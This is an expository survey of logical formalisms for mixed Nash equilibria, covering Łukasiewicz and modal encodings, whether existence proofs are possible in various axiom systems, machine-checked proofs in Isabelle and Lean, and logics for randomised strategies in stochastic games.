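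### One formula for all mixed equilibria

To describe mixed equilibria, Běhounek and colleagues also use truth values as probabilities. Each pure strategy of each player has its own variable. In matching pennies, let h₁ and t₁ be the probabilities that player 1 shows heads and tails, and h₂ and t₂ the same for player 2.

The first task is to express that h₁ and t₁ add up to exactly 1, which takes two formulas. The formula h₁ ⊕ t₁ has the value 1 exactly when the sum is at least 1, because ⊕ caps sums at 1. The formula h₁ → ¬t₁ has the value 1 exactly when h₁ ≤ 1 − t₁, which means that the sum is at most 1. With h₁ = 0.7 and t₁ = 0.5, the first formula has the value 1, but the second has only the value 0.8.

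The second task is to express expected payoffs, which Łukasiewicz logic is too weak to do. The probability that both coins show heads is h₁ times h₂. If h₁ and h₂ are equal, this product is the square of h₁, whose graph is a curve. By McNaughton's theorem, Łukasiewicz formulas can express only piecewise linear functions. Běhounek and colleagues therefore use logics with a further connective ⊙, where the value of φ ⊙ ψ is the product of the values of φ and ψ.

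If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected payoffs in matching pennies are

E₁ = (h₁ ⊙ h₂) ⊕ (t₁ ⊙ t₂) and E₂ = (h₁ ⊙ t₂) ⊕ (t₁ ⊙ h₂).

If player 1 always shows heads, the probability of a match is h₂, and if player 1 always shows tails, it is t₂. Player 2 wins with probability t₁ by always showing heads, and with probability h₁ by always showing tails. So the equilibrium formula consists of the conditions on the probabilities together with

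(h₂ → E₁) ∧ (t₂ → E₁) ∧ (t₁ → E₂) ∧ (h₁ → E₂).

When all four variables are one half, so are E₁ and E₂, and every implication has the value 1. If player 1 instead always shows heads while player 2 mixes evenly, E₂ is still one half, but h₁ is 1, so h₁ → E₂ has the value one half. The formula fails because player 2 would gain by always showing tails.

Běhounek and colleagues prove that the same construction works for every finite game that these logics can represent in this way, with any number of players. The assignments that satisfy the formula correspond one to one to the game's mixed equilibria. Nash's theorem, not the construction, guarantees that at least one such assignment exists. The construction does not cover games with infinitely many strategies, because a propositional formula cannot have a variable for each strategy. Běhounek and colleagues conjecture that propositional logics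 with quantifiers could cover these games.

### Two players without multiplication

In *Nash meets Łukasiewicz*, Preto and Finger show that two-player games do not need the product connective. The formula above uses multiplication in E₁ and E₂, where both players mix. If player 1 chooses a pure strategy a, the expected payoff U(a) is linear in player 2's probabilities, with fixed payoffs as coefficients.

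They use Nash's test that a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy in it is a best reply. It requires only comparisons between pure strategies, but it applies only to those that the player uses with positive probability. Łukasiewicz logic cannot directly express "if this probability is greater than 0", because every formula's value changes continuously. Preto and Finger solve this with the connective &. Let [U(a) ≤ U(b)] be a formula with the value 1 exactly when b is at least as good as a, and let p_b be the probability of b. Then the value of

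[U(a) ≤ U(b)] & p_b

is p_b if b is at least as good as a, or if p_b is 0. Otherwise it is lower than p_b. Now combine these formulas for all of the player's strategies b with ⊕. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the result has the value 1 exactly when every strategy in use is at least as good as a. If this holds for every strategy a of both players, the profile is an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, the condition on player 1 for a = heads reduces to

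h₁ ⊕ ((h₂ → t₂) & t₁).

Suppose player 1 mixes evenly, but player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6. Then h₂ → t₂ has the value 0.8, and 0.8 & 0.5 is 0.3, so the whole formula has the value 0.8. This value is below 1 because player 1 sometimes shows tails although heads is better.

Larger payoffs require another step. In one of their examples, two players want to coordinate on one of two options. Player 1 gets 3 if both choose the first option and 2 if both choose the second, player 2 gets 2 and 3, and both get 0 if they fail to coordinate. If player 2 chooses the options with probabilities x and y, player 1's comparison is 3x ≤ 2y. Both sides can exceed 1, and ⊕ would then cut them off. Preto and Finger therefore divide everything by 5, the sum of the coefficients, with the help of new variables:

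- c ↔ ¬(c ⊕ c ⊕ c ⊕ c) forces c to be 1/5, the only number that equals 1 minus four times itself.
- x′ → c and x ↔ (x′ ⊕ x′ ⊕ x′ ⊕ x′ ⊕ x′) together force x′ to be x/5. Similar formulas define y′.
- (x′ ⊕ x′ ⊕ x′) → (y′ ⊕ y′) then expresses the comparison, and neither side can exceed 1.

The two sides are equal when x is 2/5 and y is 3/5. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses the option they prefer with probability 3/5. The game also has two pure equilibria, in which the players coordinate.

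A coefficient of 1,000 would otherwise need 1,000 copies of a variable, so Preto and Finger introduce variables for x′ ⊕ x′, for double that, and so on. Nine doublings are enough for 1,000. This keeps the formulas short enough for a computer to write in polynomial time, so any method for deciding satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic can also be used to find equilibria in two-player games.

The encoding's satisfying assignments give exactly the equilibria. Preto and Finger say that existing approximation methods for Łukasiewicz logic would yield approximate equilibria, but they do not work this out. They also leave open how well the approach performs in practice compared with established procedures such as the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which follows a path along the corners of two polytopes until it reaches an equilibrium.

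With three players, the payoff from a pure strategy depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the comparisons are no longer linear. Equilibria can then require irrational probabilities even when all payoffs are whole numbers. Běhounek and colleagues' formula still works for such games, but Preto and Finger note that testing whether a formula with ⊙ is satisfiable can require finding roots of polynomials of any degree.

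### Expected payoff as a modality

The formulas above need a separate variable for the probability of each pure strategy. Godo and Marchioni, in *Logics for Non-Cooperative Games with Expectations*, instead use a modal logic whose models give each player a mixed strategy. The truth value of the modal formula Eφ is the average value of φ when all players randomise independently. If φ is a player's goal, Eφ is that player's expected payoff. The formulas inside E belong to a finite-valued Łukasiewicz logic and cannot themselves contain E. The connectives that combine formulas with E include multiplication and division.

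In this language, a model's mixed profile is an equilibrium if

Eφᵢ[a] → Eφᵢ

has the value 1 for every player i and every pure strategy a of that player. This is the formula for pure equilibria with E in front of each goal. It works because φᵢ[a] no longer contains i's own variables, so Eφᵢ[a] is what player i would expect from always playing a while the others keep their mixtures.

Godo and Marchioni's proof system has axioms for averages, such as E¬φ ↔ ¬Eφ, and an axiom for the independence of the players' choices. Without the independence axiom, the system would allow two coins that show heads together half the time and tails together half the time. Each coin would be fair, but player 1 would always win. The independence axiom requires the probability that both coins show heads to be one half times one half.

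The same language can express goals about expected values. Godo and Marchioni define games in which a player cares about other players' expected payoffs as well as their own, and randomises to influence these payoffs.

### Rules with infinitely many premises

The modal models of payoff tables had one point for each cell. With mixed strategies, the points can be mixed profiles. In matching pennies, these are the pairs (p, q), which fill a square with the table's four cells at its corners. Player 1 can switch to any point with the same q, and player 2 to any point with the same p. The centre is the only point from which neither player can switch to a point they prefer.

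In *A Modal Logic for Mixed Strategies*, Sack and van der Hoek (2014) presented a modal logic for strategic-form games with mixed strategies, which they describe as the first to extend logics for games in this way. The logic can reason about both mixed strategies and mixed Nash equilibria, according to the announcement of a talk by Sack in Amsterdam (ILLC, *LIRa Session*, 2014).

Sack and van der Hoek prove that their proof system is sound and strongly complete. Strong completeness means that if a formula is true wherever all the premises in a set are true, one can derive it from those premises, even if the set is infinite. Their system achieves this with several infinitary rules, each of which has infinitely many premises.

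The entry game shows why finite rules are not enough once a language can compare probabilities with rational numbers. Take the premises

f ≥ ½ − ½, f ≥ ½ − ⅓, f ≥ ½ − ¼, and so on,

where f is again the probability that the incumbent plans to fight. If all of them are true, f is at least one half, so staying out is a best reply for the entrant. But no finite number of them is enough. The first thousand, for example, are all true if f falls short of one half by one part in a million, and the entrant would then do better by entering. A proof that uses only finite rules has finitely many steps and therefore uses finitely many premises. If it reached the conclusion, the rules would be unsound. One remedy is a rule that derives f ≥ ½ from the whole infinite list.

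A logic is compact if every set of formulas is satisfiable whenever all its finite subsets are. The premises above, together with f < ½, are a counterexample to compactness. *Strong Completeness for Markovian Logics*, by Kozen, Mardare and Panangaden, deals with the same obstacle in logics for random processes with a continuous range of states, and also uses infinitary rules.

Every rule in Godo and Marchioni's system has finitely many premises, so a companion paper on the same logic, *Games for the Strategic Influence of Expectations* (2014), states its completeness theorem for finite sets of premises. This restriction is necessary because their language, which has a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1, can express every premise in the list about the incumbent. Every proof in their system is a finite text that a machine can check. A machine cannot in general check a step with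 infinitely many premises, so Sack and van der Hoek's theorem does not provide a complete axiomatisation in the full sense.

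## Can a logic prove that a mixed Nash equilibrium exists?

A formula that describes a game's mixed equilibria does not show that the game has any. It helps to separate three claims:

- **A named profile is an equilibrium.** An example is the profile in matching pennies where both players mix evenly. Proving such a claim takes only arithmetic.
- **A given game has an equilibrium.** A proof may name one, or it may show that one exists without naming it.
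- **Every finite game has an equilibrium.** This is Nash's theorem.

### Games of a fixed size

With two players and two strategies each, a mixed profile consists of four probabilities, and it is an equilibrium if they satisfy finitely many polynomial conditions. The game's eight payoffs are numbers too. The language of real numbers therefore has a sentence for "every game of this size has an equilibrium":

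∀u₁ … ∀u₈ ∃p₁ … ∃p₄ (the equilibrium conditions).

Tarski's axioms for this language are those of real closed fields. They include the axioms of ordered fields, which are the usual laws for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and ≤. The remaining axioms state that every non-negative number has a square root and that every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Tarski showed that, for every sentence of the language, these axioms prove either the sentence or its negation. The sentence above is true of the real numbers, by Nash's theorem. Since the axioms are also true of the real numbers, they cannot prove its negation, so they must prove the sentence.

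This argument uses Nash's theorem only to show that a proof from the axioms exists. One could also find a proof without knowing the theorem, by running Tarski's decision procedure. Each size of game needs its own sentence, however, because larger games have more payoffs and probabilities. The theory of real closed fields proves each of these infinitely many sentences, but no single sentence in its language covers all finite games.

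### A game with only an irrational equilibrium

The rational numbers satisfy the axioms of ordered fields but lack many roots, such as √2. So if a game has no equilibrium in rational probabilities, these axioms alone cannot prove that it has an equilibrium.

This never happens in two-player games with rational payoffs. Once we know which pure strategies each player uses, Nash's test reduces to linear equations and inequalities in the probabilities, with rational coefficients. Any solvable system of this kind has a rational solution. In 1964, Lemke and Howson gave an algebraic existence proof for two-player games that is "valid for any ordered field".

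With three players, the equilibrium conditions contain products of probabilities. *Game Logic and its Applications I* (Kaneko and Nagashima, 1996) uses a game in which player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 left or right, and player 3 near or far.

| | left, near | right, near | left, far | right, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 9 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **bottom** | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 8 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

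Let p be the probability of top, q that of left and s that of far. Left gives player 2 a payoff of 1 whenever player 1 chooses bottom, so its expected payoff is 1 − p. Right gives player 2 a payoff of 1 only with top and far, so its expected payoff is ps. Left is therefore better if p(1 + s) < 1. Similar calculations for the other players give these conditions:

- Player 1 prefers top if 3sq > 1, and bottom if 3sq < 1.
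- Player 2 prefers left if p(1 + s) < 1, and right if p(1 + s) > 1.
- Player 3 prefers near if 2pq + 8 > 9p + 9q, and far if 2pq + 8 < 9p + 9q.

No player can use a pure strategy in equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that player 3 always chooses near. Then s = 0, so player 1 chooses bottom and player 2 replies with left, but player 3 would then do better with far. The other cases lead to similar contradictions. All three players must therefore mix, which requires each of them to be indifferent:

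3sq = 1, p(1 + s) = 1 and 2pq + 8 = 9p + 9q.

Substituting q = 1/(3s) and p = 1/(1 + s) into the last equation and clearing fractions gives

24s² − 12s − 7 = 0.

The only positive solution is s = (3 + √51)/12 ≈ 0.845, which gives p ≈ 0.542 and q ≈ 0.394. Since √51 is irrational, the game has exactly one equilibrium in the real numbers and none in the rational numbers. Both number systems satisfy the axioms of ordered fields, so these axioms can neither prove nor refute that the game has an equilibrium.

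Adding the axiom about square roots is enough for this game, but other games involve other roots. Kaneko and Nagashima cite a theorem by V. Bubelis that every algebraic number between 0 and 1 occurs as a probability in an equilibrium of some three-player game. (An algebraic number is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients.)

### When can players decide what to play?

Kaneko and Nagashima use this game to study what players can know about their own equilibrium. Most logics of knowledge are propositional, but mixed strategies require numbers, so their "game logic" is a predicate logic with an operator Kᵢ for "player i knows that". It also allows infinite conjunctions, which make it possible to write common knowledge as a formula. With two players, C(A) is

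A ∧ K₁A ∧ K₂A ∧ K₁K₂A ∧ K₂K₁A ∧ …

In the strongest version of the logic, all players can carry out every proof that an outside observer could. When they know something, they know that they know it, and they never know a contradiction. All of this is common knowledge among the players.

Kaneko and Nagashima then ask when a player can reach a final decision about which strategy to play. They characterise final decisions with four axioms:

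- A final decision is a mixed strategy.
- Each player's final decision is a best response to the others' final decisions.
- If one player can reach a final decision, every player can.
- If a strategy is a player's final decision, all players know that it is.

The first two axioms imply that the players' final decisions form a Nash equilibrium. The axiom about knowledge leads to a regress. To know that a strategy is a final decision, players have to know what a final decision is, so they have to know the four axioms. They also have to know that the others know them, and so on. Kaneko and Nagashima therefore assume that the axioms are common knowledge. Then, when the players reach final decisions, it is common knowledge that these decisions form a Nash equilibrium.

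They make two more assumptions. One is that the game is solvable, which means that strategies taken from different equilibria always combine into an equilibrium. Every game with a unique equilibrium is solvable. The entry game is not, since its equilibria are not interchangeable. The other assumption is that nothing beyond the four axioms is required of a final decision. Under these assumptions, a strategy x is a final decision for player i exactly when

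∃y C(Nash(x, y)),

where y stands for strategies of the other players. There must be some particular profile containing x that is commonly known to be an equilibrium.

### Knowing that an equilibrium exists and knowing which it is

The order of ∃ and C matters. The formula ∃x C(Nash(x)) means that there is a profile that the players commonly know to be an equilibrium. It implies C(∃x Nash(x)), which means that they commonly know that some profile is an equilibrium. The converse fails, just as it can be common knowledge that a lottery has a winner without everyone knowing who it is.

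If the axioms of real closed fields are common knowledge, C(∃x Nash(x)) is provable for every finite game, because Tarski's result guarantees that a proof of ∃x Nash(x) exists and the players can carry it out. For ∃x C(Nash(x)), Kaneko and Nagashima use a "term existence theorem", by which, if neither the axioms nor A contains knowledge operators, ∃x C(A(x)) is provable from common knowledge of the axioms if and only if C(A(t)) is provable for some closed term t.

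A closed term is a name for a number that contains no variables, such as (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1). In Kaneko and Nagashima's language, closed terms are built from 0 and 1 with the four operations of arithmetic, so they name only rational numbers. None of them names the probabilities in the game with √51, so ∃x C(Nash(x)) is not provable for this game. Its negation is not provable either, because the players would have to be able to prove that no equilibrium exists, and they can prove that one does. Given the axioms for final decisions, the claim that a player can reach a final decision also can't be proved or disproved, so the "playability" of the game is formally undecidable.

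Kaneko and Nagashima describe the players as searching endlessly. The players can test one rational profile after another, and they would eventually find a rational equilibrium if the game had one, but this game has none. They also cannot conclude that they need new names for numbers, because they do not know whether a final decision is possible.

This result depends on the choice of language. If we add a symbol for square roots and an axiom about it, the players can name the equilibrium and the game becomes playable. Adding a name for every real algebraic number removes the problem for all finite games. If the language has only addition and multiplication, the players cannot name the equilibrium even in some two-player games. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads with probability one half in equilibrium, but no sum or product of zeros and ones equals one half.

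The undecidability therefore depends on the available names, not on the game. Even the original language has a formula that defines s, as the positive solution of 24s² − 12s − 7 = 0, but the term existence theorem requires a term. The ordered-field axioms fail for a more basic reason, which is that the number may not exist under them. The axioms of real closed fields guarantee that the number exists, whatever names the language has. The difference between C(∃x Nash(x)) and ∃x C(Nash(x)) also does not depend on the number language.

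A similar gap between existence and finding appears when an algorithm can read real-valued payoffs only as ever better approximations. *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* (Crook and Pauly, 2021) points out that an algorithm can find an equilibrium for every game with integer payoffs, but no algorithm can do so for every game with such real payoffs. This is true even for games with one player and two options. Suppose the options pay 0 and x, and every approximation of x so far is compatible with 0. The algorithm must eventually give an approximate probability for the option that pays 0, precise enough to rule out 0 or 1. If it rules out 1, x may turn out to be slightly negative, so that only 1 is correct. If it rules out 0, x may turn out to be slightly positive, so that only 0 is correct.

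### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

The general theorem covers games of all sizes at once and needs a different kind of proof. The standard proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The theorem states that every continuous function from such a set to itself maps at least one point to itself. The mixed profiles of a finite game form such a set.

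The proof defines a function that shifts probability towards strategies that would do better. For a given profile, let gᵢ(a) be the amount that player i would gain by switching to the pure strategy a, or 0 if there would be no gain. Let Gᵢ be the sum of these gains over all of i's pure strategies. The function replaces the probability pᵢ(a) with

(pᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Gᵢ).

Dividing by 1 + Gᵢ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If both players in matching pennies show heads, player 2 gets −1 but would get 1 from tails, a gain of 2. The function raises player 2's probability of tails from 0 to 2/3. Player 1 has nothing to gain, so stays with heads.

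The function is continuous, so it has a fixed point. At a fixed point, multiplying out the fraction gives

gᵢ(a) = pᵢ(a) · Gᵢ.

If Gᵢ were greater than 0, every pure strategy that player i uses would have a positive gain, so each would yield more than i's current expected payoff. But this expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from those strategies, so they cannot all be higher. Gᵢ is therefore 0 for every player, which means that nobody gains by switching to a pure strategy and the profile is an equilibrium. The proof shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it.

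### Machine-checked proofs

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. It uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over sets and functions as well as numbers, so the size of a game can be a variable. This is not possible in the language of real closed fields.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised the proof by Brouwer's theorem. They represent a mixed profile as a list of real numbers from 0 to 1, one for each pair of a player and a pure strategy, with each player's numbers adding up to 1. Their definition of equilibrium considers only switches to pure strategies. Isabelle's library already contained Brouwer's theorem, so the main work was to verify that its conditions hold and that every fixed point is an equilibrium. For the latter, they turn the argument about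 averages into an equation. If Gᵢ is positive and player i's expected payoff is uᵢ, each strategy a in use pays uᵢ + pᵢ(a)Gᵢ. Averaging these payoffs gives

uᵢ = uᵢ + Gᵢ · Σ pᵢ(a)²,

which is impossible because the sum of squares is positive.

The formal theorem assumes that all players have the same finite set of pure strategies. This lets Ramos and colleagues treat profiles as ordinary vectors, to which the library's results apply directly. The assumption matters little mathematically, because we can give players with fewer strategies duplicates of the ones they have and add up the duplicates' probabilities at the end. The formalisation does not include this step. Its part on pure equilibria allows each player a separate set of strategies, and there Ramos and colleagues prove, for example, that matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. They used an AI model to help write the proofs, and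 Isabelle checked the result.

Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, proved the theorem for all finite games, with a separate strategy set for each player, in the proof assistant Lean. They also derive Brouwer's theorem from a counting argument about finite sets, due to Herbert Scarf. The derivation starts with a continuous function f on the probability distributions over a finite set:

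- The coordinates of a point and of its image under f both add up to 1, so f cannot lower all the coordinates. Each point on a finite grid gets the label of one coordinate that f does not lower.
- By Scarf's theorem, there is a small cluster of grid points whose labels form a set C such that all coordinates outside C are close to 0.
- As the grid becomes finer, a sequence of such clusters with the same set C shrinks to a single point z. The coordinates of z in C add up to 1, and f lowers none of them. They cannot increase either, since the total is fixed, so f(z) = z.

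Lyu and Li then extend the result to several distributions at once, one for each player, and apply Nash's function. The whole development takes 4,768 lines.

### Which axioms does the theorem need?

Reverse mathematics studies which axioms a theorem needs, often by deriving an axiom from the theorem. Its usual base system, RCA₀, proves the existence of roughly those sets that an algorithm can compute from given ones. A stronger system, WKL₀, adds weak König's lemma, the principle that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each node has an infinite path.

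According to *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Peng and Peng, 2026), Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over the base system, so WKL₀ is enough to prove Nash's theorem for finite games. This does not show that proving Nash's theorem for finite games requires the lemma.

Peng and Peng prove that the existence of equilibria in continuous games requires weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. In these games, players may have infinitely many actions, but the sets of actions are compact and the payoffs are continuous. The proof uses a game with only one player. Given an infinite binary tree, the player chooses an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, with a penalty of 2⁻ᵐ for each m such that the first m digits do not form a node of the tree. The tree has nodes at every depth, so the player can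 make the total penalty as small as they like. An equilibrium strategy must therefore have an expected penalty of 0. Peng and Peng use such a strategy to find an infinite path by repeatedly moving to a branch that has positive probability.

The base system is enough to prove that approximate equilibria exist. For every finite game with rational payoffs and every positive tolerance, it proves that there is a profile of rational probabilities in which no player can gain as much as the tolerance by changing only their own strategy. A search through the rational profiles finds one. In the game with √51, players who cannot name the equilibrium could still find strategies from which nobody can gain even a millionth by switching.

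### Why the laws of forcing are not enough

In some games, the players' ability to force a win guarantees a pure equilibrium. Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus (2017), in *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle*, checked a theorem of this kind with two proof assistants. It concerns two-player games with finitely many outcomes. Such a game becomes a win-or-lose game if we count some outcomes as wins for player 1 and the rest as wins for player 2. If one player or the other can force a win under every such division, the original game has a pure equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to matching pennies, where neither player can force a win with pure strategies.

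Coalition Logic and ATL cannot express Nash's theorem because they have no formulas for preferences or mixed strategies. Strategy Logic can express that a pure equilibrium exists, but this formula is not valid, since matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. Van Benthem and Klein describe one role of logic as finding languages that match the structures game theorists study. Such a language can describe equilibria but may lack the means to prove that they exist.

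Allowing mixed strategies would not by itself let Coalition Logic prove that an equilibrium exists. Suppose players may mix strategies only with rational probabilities. If each mixture counts as one strategy, the result is still a game in strategic form, with infinitely many strategies, so every law of Coalition Logic holds in it. But Kaneko and Nagashima's three-player game has no equilibrium under this restriction. Any proof of Nash's theorem must therefore use some property that the real numbers have and the rational numbers lack.

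## What changes when players randomise over many rounds?

Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many pure strategies. In a game that can go on forever, players have infinitely many, because they can choose a new action after every history. Such a game may have no mixed equilibrium, and in general no algorithm can decide whether it has one.

### Stochastic games

A stochastic game is a concurrent game structure in which the current state and the players' actions determine a probability distribution over the next state instead of a single next state. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with no players is a Markov chain.

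A strategy now assigns to every history a probability distribution over actions. "Run with probability one tenth" is a memory-free strategy, also called memoryless or stationary. "Run with probability one half in the first round, one quarter in the second, and so on" requires memory if the state stays the same from round to round.

Once every player has chosen a strategy, only chance affects how play goes, so every temporal formula has a probability of being true. Many results concern games with terminal rewards, where certain states end play and give each player a payoff, and a run that never ends gives everyone 0. Each player wants a high expected payoff.

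### A game with no equilibrium

Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2014), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games*, use a game called hide-or-run. In each round a runner either hides or runs home, and a shooter with a single bullet either shoots or waits. These payoffs fit the story, with the runner's first:

| | Shooter: shoot | Shooter: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner: hide** | 1, −1 (bullet wasted) | another round |
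| **Runner: run** | 0, 0 (runner hit) | 1, −1 (runner home) |

The runner can guarantee almost 1 by running with a small probability ε in every round. Whenever the shooter shoots, the bullet hits with probability only ε. If the shooter never shoots, the runner gets home sooner or later with probability 1. In an equilibrium the runner must therefore get at least 1 − ε for every positive ε, which means exactly 1, and the shooter must get exactly −1. But the shooter can do better than −1 against any strategy of the runner:

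- If the runner always hides, the shooter can wait for ever and get 0.
- Otherwise, the shooter can wait for the first round in which the runner runs with some positive probability p, and shoot then. The shooter gets 0 with probability p and −1 otherwise.

So the game has no equilibrium, but it does have approximate ones. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. For example, the runner can run with probability ε in every round while the shooter shoots at once. The runner gets 1 − ε and could get at most 1. The shooter gets −1 + ε and cannot do better, because waiting only gives the runner a chance to get home first.

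To see which condition of Nash's theorem fails, consider memoryless strategies, with r as the probability of running and s as that of shooting. The pairs (r, s) fill a square, as the mixed profiles of matching pennies do, so the set of profiles is still closed, bounded and convex. The payoffs, however, are not continuous. Let v be the probability that the runner gets the payoff 1. Going through one round gives

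v = r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s + (1 − r)(1 − s)v,

and hence v = (r + s − 2rs)/(r + s − rs), unless r and s are both 0. If the shooter always waits, v is 1 for every positive r, however small, but 0 for r = 0.

In hide-or-run, if the shooter waits for ever, running with any positive probability in each round is a best reply. As that probability shrinks to zero, these strategies converge to never running, which is the worst reply. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) points out that negative results of this kind rely on players being able to keep play going for ever while they try to improve their payoffs. The shooter does this by waiting for ever against a runner who always hides.

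The payoff for endless play also affects which equilibria exist. In an ordinary payoff table, adding 1 to all of a player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged. But if we add 1 to the shooter's payoffs in the table above and keep endless play at 0, hide-or-run gains an equilibrium in which the runner always hides and the shooter shoots at once. The shooter gets 0 and would also get 0 by waiting for ever. Bouyer and colleagues pointed this out to correct two earlier papers that had presented a game of this kind as having no equilibrium. They left open whether every two-player game with non-negative terminal rewards has an equilibrium. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, still describe the question as open for two players who each want to reach certain states.

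### Forcing with a given probability

Probabilistic ATL, which Taolue Chen and Jian Lu introduced in 2007, adds a probability to the forcing operator. The formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥p ψ

means that C has a joint strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least p, whatever the other players do. In matching pennies, each player can force a win with probability one half, but no more. In hide-or-run, let "safe" be true at the end states where the runner gets 1. Then ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩P≥p F safe is true for every p below 1 and false for p = 1.

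Superadditivity holds only in a weaker form. If two disjoint coalitions can each force a result with probability 0.9, each result fails with probability at most 0.1, so together they can force both with probability at least 0.8.

The logic must also specify whether the members of a coalition can toss a common coin. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two robots trying to get through a guarded door. In each round, each robot either crosses or hides, and an opponent scans one of them. A robot that crosses alone gets through unless the opponent scans it, in which case the robots can try again. If both cross at once, they break.

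With a common coin, the robots can pick one of themselves at random in each round and eventually succeed with probability 1. Without it, they cannot. If only one robot might cross in a given round, the opponent can scan that one, and if both might cross, they might also collide. But they can get as close to certainty as they like. If each crosses with probability ε, a round ends in success with probability ε(1 − ε) and in a collision with probability ε², so they succeed in the end with probability

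ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

Brice and colleagues note that probabilistic ATL treats a coalition as a single player, and so implicitly assumes that its members share a common coin when they randomise. A newer variant, Individually Randomised ATL, drops this assumption, which makes some questions harder. For example, whether a team can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can be decided in polynomial time with a common coin, but is NP-complete without one.

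### The equilibrium formula with probabilities

Strategy Logic expresses equilibrium with deterministic strategies and goals that a player either achieves or does not. Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*, let its variables range over randomised strategies and add terms for probabilities. The term P[x₁, …, xₙ](ψ) is the probability of ψ when each player i follows xᵢ. Formulas can add, multiply and compare such terms. If γᵢ is player i's goal, this formula means that an equilibrium exists:

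∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ⋀ᵢ ∀y ( P[x₋ᵢ, y](γᵢ) ≤ P[x](γᵢ) ).

Here x is the whole profile, and (x₋ᵢ, y) is the profile in which player i alone switches to y. The left-hand side is i's probability of success after the switch, and the right-hand side is the probability before it. The formula is true in matching pennies because of the even mix, whereas the corresponding Strategy Logic formula was false.

The logic can also express expected payoffs, as sums of probabilities with fixed weights. In hide-or-run, the runner's expected payoff is P[x₁, x₂](F safe), and the shooter's is the negative of this. The equilibrium formula is false when these payoffs replace the probabilities of the goals. If we add a positive constant ε to the right-hand side, the formula means that an ε-equilibrium exists, which is true.

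Defining equilibrium requires comparing two unknown probabilities. Stochastic Game Logic, an earlier language, can compare probabilities only with constants, so according to Aminof and colleagues it cannot in general express equilibrium.

Aminof and colleagues also translate probabilistic ATL into their logic, using ∃ for the strategies of the coalition's members and ∀ for those of the other players. Each member randomises separately in this translation, so "the team can force success with probability 1" is false for the two robots, though it would be true if they shared a coin.

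Another of their formulas describes a system, player 1, that must work when all the other players respond rationally:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀xₙ (the others' strategies are best responses → P[x](ψ) = 1).

The formula is also true if player 1 has a strategy that leaves the others with no equilibrium among themselves, since the implication then holds trivially. Some stochastic games have no equilibrium, so a designer who uses this formula has to check separately that the others have one.

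### Comparing copies of a game

Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, take a different approach for games in which players take turns. Their logic, HyperSt², compares several copies of the same game. Variables s and s′ stand for the current states of two copies, and each quantifier over strategies lists the copies to which it applies. With two players who want to reach states marked t₁ and t₂, an equilibrium exists if

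∀s ∀s′ (initₛ ∧ initₛ′) → ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ₛ,ₛ′ ( ‖1‖ₛ′ P(F t₁ in s) ≥ P(F t₁ in s′) ∧ ‖2‖ₛ′ P(F t₂ in s) ≥ P(F t₂ in s′) ).

Both copies begin at the initial state. The operator ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ₛ,ₛ′ selects a strategy for each player and uses it in both copies. Then ‖1‖ₛ′ replaces player 1's strategy in the second copy with an arbitrary one, while player 2 keeps the same strategy there. The inequality means that player 1 does at least as well in the first copy, where nobody has deviated. The other half does the same for player 2. (The printed formula has player 2's goal in one place where player 1's belongs.)

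HyperSt² can express other comparisons of this kind, for example that player 1 has a strategy that does at least as well as any other, whatever strategy player 2 uses.

### What an algorithm can decide

For memoryless strategies, questions about a stochastic game can be translated into questions about real numbers. Aminof and colleagues introduce a variable for the probability with which each strategy chooses each action at each state. A quantifier over strategies becomes a series of quantifiers over these variables, with the condition that the probabilities at each state add up to 1. Equations like the one for v in hide-or-run determine the probability of achieving a goal, with an extra condition for cases such as r = s = 0, where the equation has many solutions. This translation produces a sentence in the language of real numbers, and by Tarski's theorem an algorithm can decide whether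 such a sentence is true.

The translation also works in the other direction, even with one player and no randomness in the game itself. Every real number equals 1/p − 1/q for some probabilities p and q below one half, so a strategy can represent any real number by choosing two actions with these probabilities. Model checking for Probabilistic Strategy Logic is therefore at least as hard as deciding sentences about real numbers.

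With unlimited memory, this method fails because a strategy may use a different distribution after each of infinitely many histories. Model checking is then undecidable for both logics.

| Strategies | Probabilistic Strategy Logic | HyperSt² |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited memory** | undecidable | undecidable |
| **Memoryless, randomised** | memory exponential in the game and triple-exponential in the formula | decidable, as for any fixed bound on memory |
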